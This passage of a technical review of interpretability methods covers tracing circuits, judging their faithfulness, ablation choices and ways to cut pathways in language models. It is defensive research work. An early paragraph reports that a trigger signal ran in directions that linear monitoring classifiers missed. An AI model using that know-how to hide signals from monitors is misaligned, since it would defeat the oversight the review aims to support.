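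Replacing the residual stream at the last position, at any layer, with its value from the noisy run removed the preference for French, so the signal there was necessary throughout. Noise sometimes made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated the test at three layers with common English words in place of the trigger, which still removed about 95% of the effect. No other position held a working copy of the signal. However, the replacement affects everything at that position, including what the model needs for an ordinary continuation, and can make the output nonsensical.

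Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers, a standard monitoring tool, to tell French from English in the residual stream of each layer. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified the triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers. The researchers conclude that the signal travels in directions perpendicular to the one that normally separates the two languages. Their direct test of this was inconclusive because they couldn't find a stable French direction for comparison in layers 16 to 29. The evidence is stronger that a search for French-like activity in those layers would miss the trigger, even though a cut there stops it from working.

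## Whether a traced circuit is the one the model uses

The usual evidence for a circuit is that it reproduces the model's output when everything outside it is ablated. A circuit can pass this test and still differ from the one the model uses in an ordinary run. Cutting it may then leave the real pathway intact, or break the behaviour only on the test prompts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

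Wang and colleagues set three standards for their indirect-object circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, $F(M)$ is the same average for the full model, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of parts $K$ also ablated.

- *Faithfulness* requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$.
- *Completeness* requires the two to stay close when they lose the same parts, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ must be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
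- *Minimality* requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter. For at least one subset $K$, removing $v$ as well must noticeably change $F(C \setminus K)$.

Later papers usually report faithfulness on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's normalised scale, where the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads. Its logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance, measured from zero rather than from the empty circuit's score.

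Their example of a faithful but incomplete circuit comes from a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one to succeed. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful. The completeness test exposes the omission when $K$, the set of components removed from both the model and the circuit being tested, is the whole first circuit. The full model still works through the second circuit, but nothing remains of the first. This is the OR arrangement again, in which cutting one faithful circuit leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

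Completeness is much harder to check. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model revealed no large gap between the two. A greedy search for the subset with the largest gap found one of 3.09, nearly the full logit difference. They also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it would have ranked above the larger circuit on faithfulness alone. Random subsets showed that it was less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Even a complete circuit may not provide insight, since the full model passes the test perfectly.

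Minimality is the weakest of the three, because a component needs only one favourable subset to pass. Every head in the circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, including the backup heads, whose main role begins only when other heads fail. A component can therefore pass without doing much in an ordinary run.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

If several circuits pass the same tests, those tests cannot show which one the model uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible sub-network by itself, and 85 of them got every answer right.

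The researchers then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a way that matched its activations. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, taking two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when values from other inputs were swapped in. This didn't single out one algorithm either, because they found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

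Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered that number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs (with a little noise added), so the tests rule out very few circuits. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a harmless connection. Testing a language model's circuit on thousands of varied prompts would rule out more alternatives. But the problem also occurs in GPT-2 small, where Bhaskar and colleagues' 12 searches returned equally faithful circuits that only partly overlapped.

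Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is useful for prediction or control. Uniqueness does matter for cutting, because if two circuits are each sufficient, removing a part that only one of them contains may leave the other working. A part that every sufficient circuit contains is a better target, because removing it leaves no sufficient circuit, but such parts can't be identified from a single search.

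### Optimal ablation

All three of Wang and colleagues' standards depend on what replaces the ablated signals. Li and Janson, who distinguished deletion from spoofing, propose a replacement that keeps spoofing as small as possible. *Optimal ablation* sets a component to the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x; a)$ is the model's output on prompt $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the normal output. In practice, the researchers start with $a$ at the component's average value and adjust it by gradient descent.

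No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less expected damage than $a^*$, the constant that minimizes it. Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can do better. Resampling from a randomly chosen prompt picks a different value each time, so its expected damage is an average over those values, which can't be lower than the minimum.

The toy network illustrates this. Take $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(A) = A^2$ as before, with inputs 0 and 1 equally common, so the normal outputs are 0 and 12. Ablating $f_0$ gives these errors:

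| Replacement for the output of $f_0$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50 |
| Its value on a random input | 34 |
| Its average, 1 | 20 |
| The best constant, about 1.58 | 12.1 |

None of these replacements carries any information about the current input. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the damage beyond 12.1 is therefore spoofing.

In GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under random resampling and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with those three methods thus seems to come from the replacement values rather than from removing the component. Matched counterfactual prompts did much better. Loss under optimal ablation was 89% of the loss with these prompts, and the two methods ranked components similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

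The choice of ablation method also affects which circuits look good. Li and Janson compared the hand-found circuits for two tasks with optimised circuits of at most the same size. The optimised circuits had 29% and 42% less loss under optimal ablation, and 70% to 85% less under the other ablations. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuits probably contain the important parts, so a method that rates them so poorly must be measuring spoofing. This assumes that the hand-found circuits are right, which is the point in question. Optimal ablation may also make a circuit look better than it is, because a trained constant can act as a helpful background setting that the circuit lacks by itself.

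### When the worse circuit gets the better score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) tested whether faithfulness at least shows which of two circuits is better. It used four tasks in ordinary trained models, including indirect objects and Greater-Than (completing a date range with a later year), and ten tasks in small models built to perform a known computation.

They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence from the full model's probabilities. They scored its behaviour on 100 other prompts, usually by the share of answers that matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, they used the share of completions that named a later year. A *misranking* is a pair of equally sized circuits in which the one with worse behaviour has the better faithfulness.

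The first experiment started from a published or known circuit instead of using a search method. It swapped some of the circuit's parts for others and compared the edited versions with one another. On Greater-Than, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of pairs under resampling, 6.2% under averages and 53.4% under zeros. The pairs misranked under zeros had a large average difference in behaviour, 25.5 percentage points. But averages did worse than zeros when the published indirect-object circuit was compared with its edited versions, misranking 33.9% of pairs against 3.9%.

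The second experiment compared circuits found by search methods. ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG appeared earlier, and Edge-SP trains a mask over the edges. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs on the four tasks in ordinary models, followed by the average loss in behaviour for those pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
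| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The researchers attribute the misrankings to *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it, and this affects some circuits more than others. To test the explanation, they selected 100 misrankings that held up on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 combinations per case, and a reversal counted only if the same combination also worked on the second set of prompts. The result supports the explanation, but the 96 reversals alone don't show how often the same search would reverse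 a correct ranking.

The researchers measured behaviour while the circuits ran on resampled signals, so a "better" circuit is one that did better under resampling. This weakens the comparison between ablations most. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that zeros and resampled values rank circuits very differently, but not that resampling is right. A study that measured behaviour under zeros might have found fault with resampling instead.

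This objection applies less to the range from 13.2% to 24.4%, because both scores come from resampling. One score compares whole probability distributions and the other compares answers, and they use different prompts. The losses are also small. With 100 test prompts and three resampled runs of each, one percentage point is three answers on a task with one answer per prompt, so some of these misrankings are probably close to ties.

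Matching the full model's answers does not prove that a circuit is the model's mechanism, as the researchers acknowledge. The behaviour score does track known mechanisms to some extent. The ten circuits known by construction matched their full models on 97% to 100% of answers, and replacing three quarters of the indirect-object circuit lowered its score from 99% to an average of 48%. But on a task about completing Python documentation, the published circuit scored only 34%, and several search methods found circuits that scored slightly higher. The firmest conclusion is that the choice of ablation can determine which of two circuits looks better, so a ranking that holds under only one ablation is weak evidence.

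### Other wordings of the same task

A circuit is traced from a particular set of prompts, and the model may use more than one mechanism to handle them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing prompts from two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. A circuit traced from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, as good as or better than the specialised circuits. Nearly all its edges were also in one or both of those circuits. Its high faithfulness therefore gave no indication that the prompts involved two different mechanisms.

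The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in only one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

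Any shortfall larger than sampling noise counted as a failed transfer, so some failures are mild. The structural evidence is also modest, since pairs of circuits that failed in both directions shared a median of 45% of their combined edges, compared with 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. All nine pairs for repeating a sequence transferred in both directions, so a change of wording doesn't always matter.

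Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, give a clearer example of what goes wrong. They studied whether models expect a person or a thing to come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, while "The bridge was flooded by the" calls for a thing. In each of four models, they found a circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to below 10%, and a second search that excluded the original circuit found no strong substitute. By these tests, the circuits were sufficient and necessary.

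They then changed the sentences and used names instead of common nouns as the possible answers. The full models still chose correctly 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time. When only the answers changed, the circuits' accuracy was 69% to 89%. When only the sentences changed, three circuits stayed at 70% or more, but Qwen 3's circuit, by far the smallest, fell to 33%. Punzo and colleagues conclude that the circuits are neither complete nor unique. Cutting those 20 edges would stop the behaviour on the original prompts, but it might miss other parts that the full models evidently use when the wording and answers change.

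### Where to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the best place to change a fact is where tracing finds it, using 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited that layer with ROME, Meng and colleagues' own method, which makes a small change to one MLP block's output matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

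At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, tracing effects and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two figures may overstate the case. ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to restore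 the right answer on a noisy prompt, the same situation as in causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Tracing finds where information is present during a run. An edit has to change the output, and it can do so from a layer other than the one tracing finds, by overriding what the layers in between contribute.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that some ways of locating a fact are more useful than others. They confirmed that using causal tracing or attribution patching to choose what to update was often no better than updating the whole model. They argued that these methods tend to pick out late components that turn a known fact into an answer, because those components affect the output most directly. They instead looked for the earlier MLP blocks that look up the fact. For facts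 about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a simple classifier became much better at reading the sport from the activations. For general facts, they used path patching to find the heads and MLP blocks that write the answer to the output, then traced back to the MLP blocks that feed into those components.

They fine-tuned only the selected parts of three models with seven to nine billion parameters, to replace some athletes' sports with false ones. The tests went beyond the prompts used for editing:

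- On multiple-choice questions, editing the lookup layers beat the other selections by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer.
- When the researchers retrained the edited models on half of the original facts, up to 63% of the other half returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.
- In early layers, classifiers could still read the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by tracing. After edits to the lookup layers, they did so much less often.

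The advantage depended on the task. For instance, most selections did about equally well when the goal was to change the sport of every basketball player. The retraining test was informative for only one task, because on the others the facts came back too easily or not at all.

The two papers are compatible. Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit changed the answer to a prompt, which an edit almost anywhere can do. Guo and colleagues measured whether the original fact was still available by another route, which did depend on where the edit was made. This suggests removing information by intervening where it enters the residual stream, even when late components have larger effects on the output.

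### The subspace-patching illusion

Researchers often patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of removing the whole component, hoping to change one feature and leave the rest alone. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the behaviour as intended even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

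To patch a direction $v$ of length 1 from prompt A into prompt B, compute

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + \big(v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B\big)\, v$$

Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3$$

The signal travels through $h_3$. The first unit, $h_1$, also holds $x$ but is not connected to the output. The second, $h_2$, would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the researchers call it *dormant*.

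Suppose we patch from an input of 3 into an input of 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Patching $h_3$, the unit that carries the signal, gives the same output. Patching along $v$ changes the output because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch uses that difference to activate the dormant unit.

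Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers' attention away from one of the two name positions. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Even so, an optimisation method found a direction in that block's hidden activations that reduced the logit difference by 46.7% when patched from a prompt with the names in the opposite order. Patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8%.

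The block's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect on anything later. One check for the illusion is therefore to remove the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero, then patch again. This reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar check, where its effect fell only from 141% to 128%. That direction lies where the S-inhibition heads are known to send the position signal, and further experiments supported its role.

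The illusion may help explain Hase and colleagues' result. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP block is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit of the kind ROME makes. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one of their arguments is that an explanation found this way is still useful if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy example are somewhat arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the illusory direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that this defence is weaker in a real transformer, where the rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

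Wu and colleagues' argument seems reasonable for steering an output on familiar prompts, but it is less reassuring for cutting a pathway. If we remove the illusory direction from the toy network, the hidden state becomes $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and the output is $-x + x = 0$. The behaviour stops only because the dormant unit now cancels the signal. The third unit still holds $x$, and any other component that read it would receive all of the information.

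## Ways to cut a pathway

A circuit only has to be able to produce a behaviour by itself, whereas a cut has to interrupt every route that can produce it. The difference is easy to see in a small OR arrangement with two routes:

- input → A → output
- input → B → output

The two edges through A form a faithful circuit, but this circuit contains no cut, because B still produces the behaviour when both edges are removed. A cut must include an edge from each route, such as input → A and B → output.

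Now suppose A and B both feed a later component D, and only D feeds the output. Every faithful circuit then includes the edge from D to the output, and cutting that edge blocks both routes. A traced circuit is therefore a good guide to where to cut only if the routes merge somewhere.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) works out the rule for graphs with AND, OR and ADDER junctions. An ADDER sums its inputs, so each lost edge weakens it. The smallest faithful circuit has every edge into the AND and ADDER junctions but only one edge into each OR. The smallest set of edges whose removal stops everything has every edge into the OR and ADDER junctions but only one into each AND. Most search methods work by noising, so they find one branch of an OR at best. The researchers added denoising to three such methods in GPT-2 small and compared circuits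 of equal size. On all three tasks, removing the circuits found by the combined search damaged the traced behaviour more than removing those found by noising alone.

### Do the surviving circuits still work?

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that the smallest cut is the smallest set that includes at least one part of every faithful circuit, assuming that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. One of the paper's examples breaks this assumption. Six components feed an XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component sends $x_2$, the second and third both send $x_1$, the fourth and fifth both send the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the sixth always sends 0. Each pair of equal inputs cancels, so the network outputs $x_2$.

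The first component gives the right answer alone. So do the second and fourth together, because their two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Removing only the first component from the full network leaves an output of 0, because the other components cancel in pairs. This contradicts the rule that a cut must include a part of each circuit, since the circuit made of the second and fourth components is untouched and its answer is canceled by the components around it.

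Language models also contain components with opposing effects, so the only reliable way to test a cut is to run the full model with the cut in place. Circuit researchers call this a test of *necessity*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures necessity as the model's accuracy when the circuit's edges carry counterfactual values and all other edges carry their normal values.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits while penalising edges that earlier circuits had used. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. But removing the first circuit from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, although 1,193 edges of the second circuit were still in place. Either both circuits needed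 the shared edges, or the leftover parts interfered as in the XOR network. The search rewarded circuits whose removal breaks the behaviour, so these circuits do work as cuts, but they are very large.

The same researchers found a path of only three edges that reached 86.7% accuracy alone. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of a head in the eleventh layer, then to the output. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. One missing edge already breaks the path, so the second cut must do its damage through something else that these edges carry. At 31% accuracy, the model picks the wrong name more often than the right one, so the cuts did more than remove information. Wang and colleagues had found that this head pushes against the right answer in an ordinary run, which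 is a good reason not to infer a part's normal role from what it can do alone.

Some behaviours can be disabled with a smaller cut than others. Oskin searched twice, from different starting points, for a small set of components sufficient for a single prediction. In a fifth of the cases where both searches succeeded, the two sets had no components in common. In *Circuit Condensation*, the median share of edges that mattered individually in indirect-object circuits was zero for ordinary models. By contrast, Punzo and colleagues found no substitute for the 20 edges that disabled their animacy circuits. In Qwen 3 4B, the most damaging alternative set of 20 left faithfulness at 0.583, compared with 0.015 for the original set.

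### Whole components and single weights

The simplest thing to cut is a whole attention head or MLP block. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a switch $\xi_i$ on each head:

$$a = \sum_i \xi_i\, h_i\, W_{O,i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the head's weighted average of values, $W_{O,i}$ is its block of the output matrix, and $a$ is what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. Setting $\xi_i$ to 0 while the model runs has the same effect as permanently filling $W_{O,i}$ with zeros. Adding the head's average output to the layer's bias as well replaces the head's output with its average instead of zero. Neither edit slows the model down. Resampling cannot be built into the weights because it needs an output from another prompt.

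Ablating a whole head or block has the drawback that every later component loses everything it was sending. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, when EAP-IG chose the circuits, ablating the components of a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. For circuits of individual MLP neurons, the gap was 29.4 points.

One can also set individual weights to zero, which changes the model permanently. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used examples of sycophancy, where a model defers to a user's mistaken opinion, to choose which weights to remove. The pruned model was also less sycophantic on other examples and largely kept its general abilities, but it became less likely to revise an answer when a credible source supplied new information. The two behaviours shared some weights, so they overlapped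 even at the level of individual weights.

### Edges and paths

Cutting an edge removes one component's output from the input of one later component, while other later components still receive it. This loses less information than removing the first component entirely, but a transformer has no separate weights for most edges. A later head applies the same query matrix to the whole residual stream, regardless of which components wrote to it. In GPT-2 small, an earlier head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, so one could edit the later head's matrices to ignore that subspace. But this would also block anything other components had written there.

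An edge cut therefore usually has to happen while the model runs. If the edge goes from $u$ to $v$, the software remembers $u$'s output $z_u$ and corrects the input of $v$ alone:

$$\text{input}_v = h - z_u + \mu_u$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $\mu_u$ is the replacement value, which may be zero. For a dozen edges, this means a dozen small corrections per token. The arithmetic is negligible, although the heads of a layer can no longer all share one input.

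Finding the edges takes far more memory than cutting them, because methods like that of Bhaskar and colleagues store every earlier output separately. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) reports that the memory needed by a similar method grows with the fourth power of the number of layers, and that running it on Llama-3.2-1B exceeds the memory of a 24-gigabyte processor. The paper reduces this growth to the third power by keeping only edges from the current and previous block. This restriction is risky when planning a cut, because links between heads in GPT-2 typically span about five layers and could be missed.

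Cutting one path is narrower still. To cut only the path from $u$ through $v$ to $w$, the software has to compute $v$ twice, once with $u$'s output and once without. It passes the version without $u$'s output to $w$ and the normal version to everything else. Each further component on the path also needs an extra run. Writing this into the weights would require a second copy of $v$. Because the cut is so narrow, it leaves nearly all other information intact, but it does not block other paths that carry the same fact.

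### Attention between positions

Attention knockout also has to happen at run time, because the positions it blocks depend on the prompt and no fixed weight can represent them. It adds little computation, since every transformer that generates text already uses a mask to stop positions from attending to later ones. *Map the Flow* (2025), which traces information through models that answer questions about videos, makes its cuts by editing this mask. In practical use, deciding which positions to block in unlabelled text would be harder than blocking them.

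A knockout removes everything that would have passed between the two positions, so *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) adds controls. It studies how a model chooses between options that each have a marker, a name and a description. The researchers block a marker from attending to its option's name in every head over four consecutive layers, then compare the effect with that of blocking the same marker's attention to the description, the question or the other options. If all of these blocks did similar harm, the result would reveal little about the name.

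### Projecting out a direction

A direction isn't tied to one place in the graph. Removing it at every layer removes whatever any component writes along it, on all routes at once, so researchers don't need to know the routes. For a direction $\hat r$ of length 1, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - \hat r\, \hat r^\top h$$

*From Directions to Cones* (2025), a study of how models represent facts, applies this at every token position and at two points in each layer. Unlike an edge cut, it has an exact equivalent in the weights. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives it as

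$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} - \hat r\, \hat r^\top W_{\text{out}}$$

for each matrix that writes to the residual stream. The stream is a sum, so if none of its terms has a component along $\hat r$, the sum has none either. The embeddings and any biases need the same treatment. The edited model runs at its normal speed. The run-time version costs one dot product and one subtraction at each point, and has the advantage that an operator can switch it off.

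Zero may be an unusual value along a direction, just as it may be for a whole component. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), which studies race and gender bias in hiring decisions, describes shifting the projection to a chosen target value instead. The weights can also be edited to do this. After the edit above, adding the target value times $\hat r$ to every token's embedding sets the projection to that value, and no later layer will change it.

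Removing a direction also loses information about other features that overlap with it. Suppose three features share two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another. If we remove the first feature's direction, the other two end up pointing in opposite directions. A decoder can still recognise either one alone, but when both are active they cancel completely, and the model can't distinguish this from neither being active.

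Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested projection on Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to reply to some prompts with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The 100 prompts conflicted mildly with values that developers commonly train into models, for example by asking for a message with an unkind premise, and the model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them. To find the direction for this behaviour, Jalal-Kamali took half of the prompts and subtracted the average layer-40 activation before an answer from the average before a clarifying question. For the test on the other half, Jalal-Kamali removed this direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back, and then repeated the procedure with the halves swapped.

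| Clarifying questions on 50 test prompts | No projection | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The directions from the two halves were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.82. Adding the direction at layer 40 also raised the rate, to 86% at the highest strength. These results are good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. However, the random control is weaker than it looks, because the activations have 8,192 dimensions and a random direction captures on average only 1/8,192 of their squared length. A stricter control would remove another direction along which the activations vary just as much. Across the two splits, 12 of the original 44 clarifying questions remained and 2 new ones appeared, so the behaviour doesn't depend entirely on this direction.

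A projection is not necessarily safer when applied to a smaller part of the model. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) studied sycophancy in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP block with many smaller ones and use only a few of them per token. The researchers subtracted a sycophancy direction at whole blocks, single heads and single experts. In all three cases, this reduced sycophancy but also harmed knowledge retention. They argue for subtracting the direction only when sycophancy is present, and in proportion to its strength. That requires measuring sycophancy on each prompt, which a fixed projection in the weights can't do.

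### Twelve edges in GPT-2

Li and colleagues designed a way to search for a cut without first finding a circuit. They define a behaviour as a type of text on which the model's loss is below some threshold $K$. Removing the behaviour means raising that loss above $K$ without raising the loss on any unrelated type of text.

Their target was toxic language in GPT-2 small, using the graph with 11,611 edges. As in Edge Pruning, each edge $e$ has a mask value $w_e$ between 0 and 1, which blends the earlier component's normal output with a replacement (here either zero or its average). All masks start at 1, so training begins with the intact model. Corrected for a misprint, the quantity that training minimises is

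$$\mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{ordinary}}) - \alpha\, \mathcal{L}(W, D_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda(t) \sum_e (1 - w_e)$$

The first term keeps the loss on ordinary text low, the second raises it on toxic text, and the third limits the number of cuts. (The paper prints the last sum with $w_e$ in place of $1 - w_e$. That would reward extra cuts, but the paper's text describes a penalty on them.) The weight $\lambda(t)$ grows during training, so the search can first find a set of cuts that works and then reduce it.

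After training, the algorithm cuts every edge whose mask is at or below a threshold and fully restores the others. This rounding can change the result, because the result may have depended on partly cut edges. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues penalised $\sqrt{1 - w_e}$ instead. The penalty is then 1.41 for half-cutting two edges but 1 for cutting one completely, which pushes the masks towards 0 or 1 before rounding.

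The ordinary text came from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the toxic text came from posts on a 4chan message board that were rated highly toxic. Li and colleagues compared their cuts with three ways of changing the weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on toxic text. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. Joint fine-tuning uses the first two terms of the objective above but adjusts the model's weights instead of a mask. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1.

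| Model | Loss on toxic text | Mean toxicity of completions | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges set to zero | 5.027 | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges set to averages | 4.895 | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
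| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Cutting 12 edges lowered the mean toxicity of completions by 28% and barely affected ordinary text. On prompts where the original completions had scored above 0.9, the average fell from 0.944 to 0.567. If the model sampled its completions at random, part of this larger drop is probably regression to the mean, because the original model would also score lower on those prompts if it were sampled again. The comparison also lacks a control in which 12 random edges are cut.

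Neither cut removed the behaviour by Li and colleagues' own definition. On average, the 12-edge cut made each token of toxic text only about 7% less likely, and the 84-edge cut made it about 6% more likely. The definition applies to toxic text that the original model predicts well, which the researchers identified by a loss below 5. On that text, the loss rose from 4.435 to 4.486 with 12 edges cut and to 4.470 with 84, still well under 5. One likely reason is that most words in a toxic comment are ordinary, so a model can become less likely to write slurs and still predict the rest of the comment as well as before. If so, average loss is a poor measure of what the researchers wanted to stop, and the toxicity scores are more informative.

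The 12-edge cut did better than task arithmetic on toxicity and on ordinary text. Task arithmetic did better at raising the loss on toxic text, where higher loss counts as success. It raised that loss to 5.357 overall and to 4.827 on the text that the original model predicted well. Li and colleagues also say that the cut beat task arithmetic on every measure, which these results of theirs contradict.

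Joint fine-tuning came much closer to the definition's first requirement. It made toxic text about a thousand times less likely per token, nearly eliminated toxic completions and slightly improved the loss on ordinary text. But when ordinary text followed a toxic passage, the correct next token became about 16 times less likely, so the method's near-zero toxicity score may partly reflect incoherent completions. The score can be misleading, because gradient ascent also brought it to almost zero while ruining the model. The 12-edge cut kept the model as coherent after toxic text as it was originally, but much of the toxicity remained.

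Comparing the two cuts doesn't isolate the effect of cutting more edges, because they also used different replacement values and settings of $\alpha$. The 84-edge cut even improved the loss on ordinary text. The mask was trained on this kind of text, so it may have acted partly as light fine-tuning.

The smaller experiment came closer to removing a behaviour. Li and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then used 30 examples to find a cut that would stop it recognising the digit 3. They had merged the digits into five pairs, each with one output, so disconnecting the output for 3 would also have disconnected its partner. Cutting 400 of about 38,000 edges lowered accuracy on new images of 3 from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell from 99% to 97%. Each edge in this network is a single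 weight, so the cut can be permanent.

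## Attempts to remove harmful behaviour by cutting pathways

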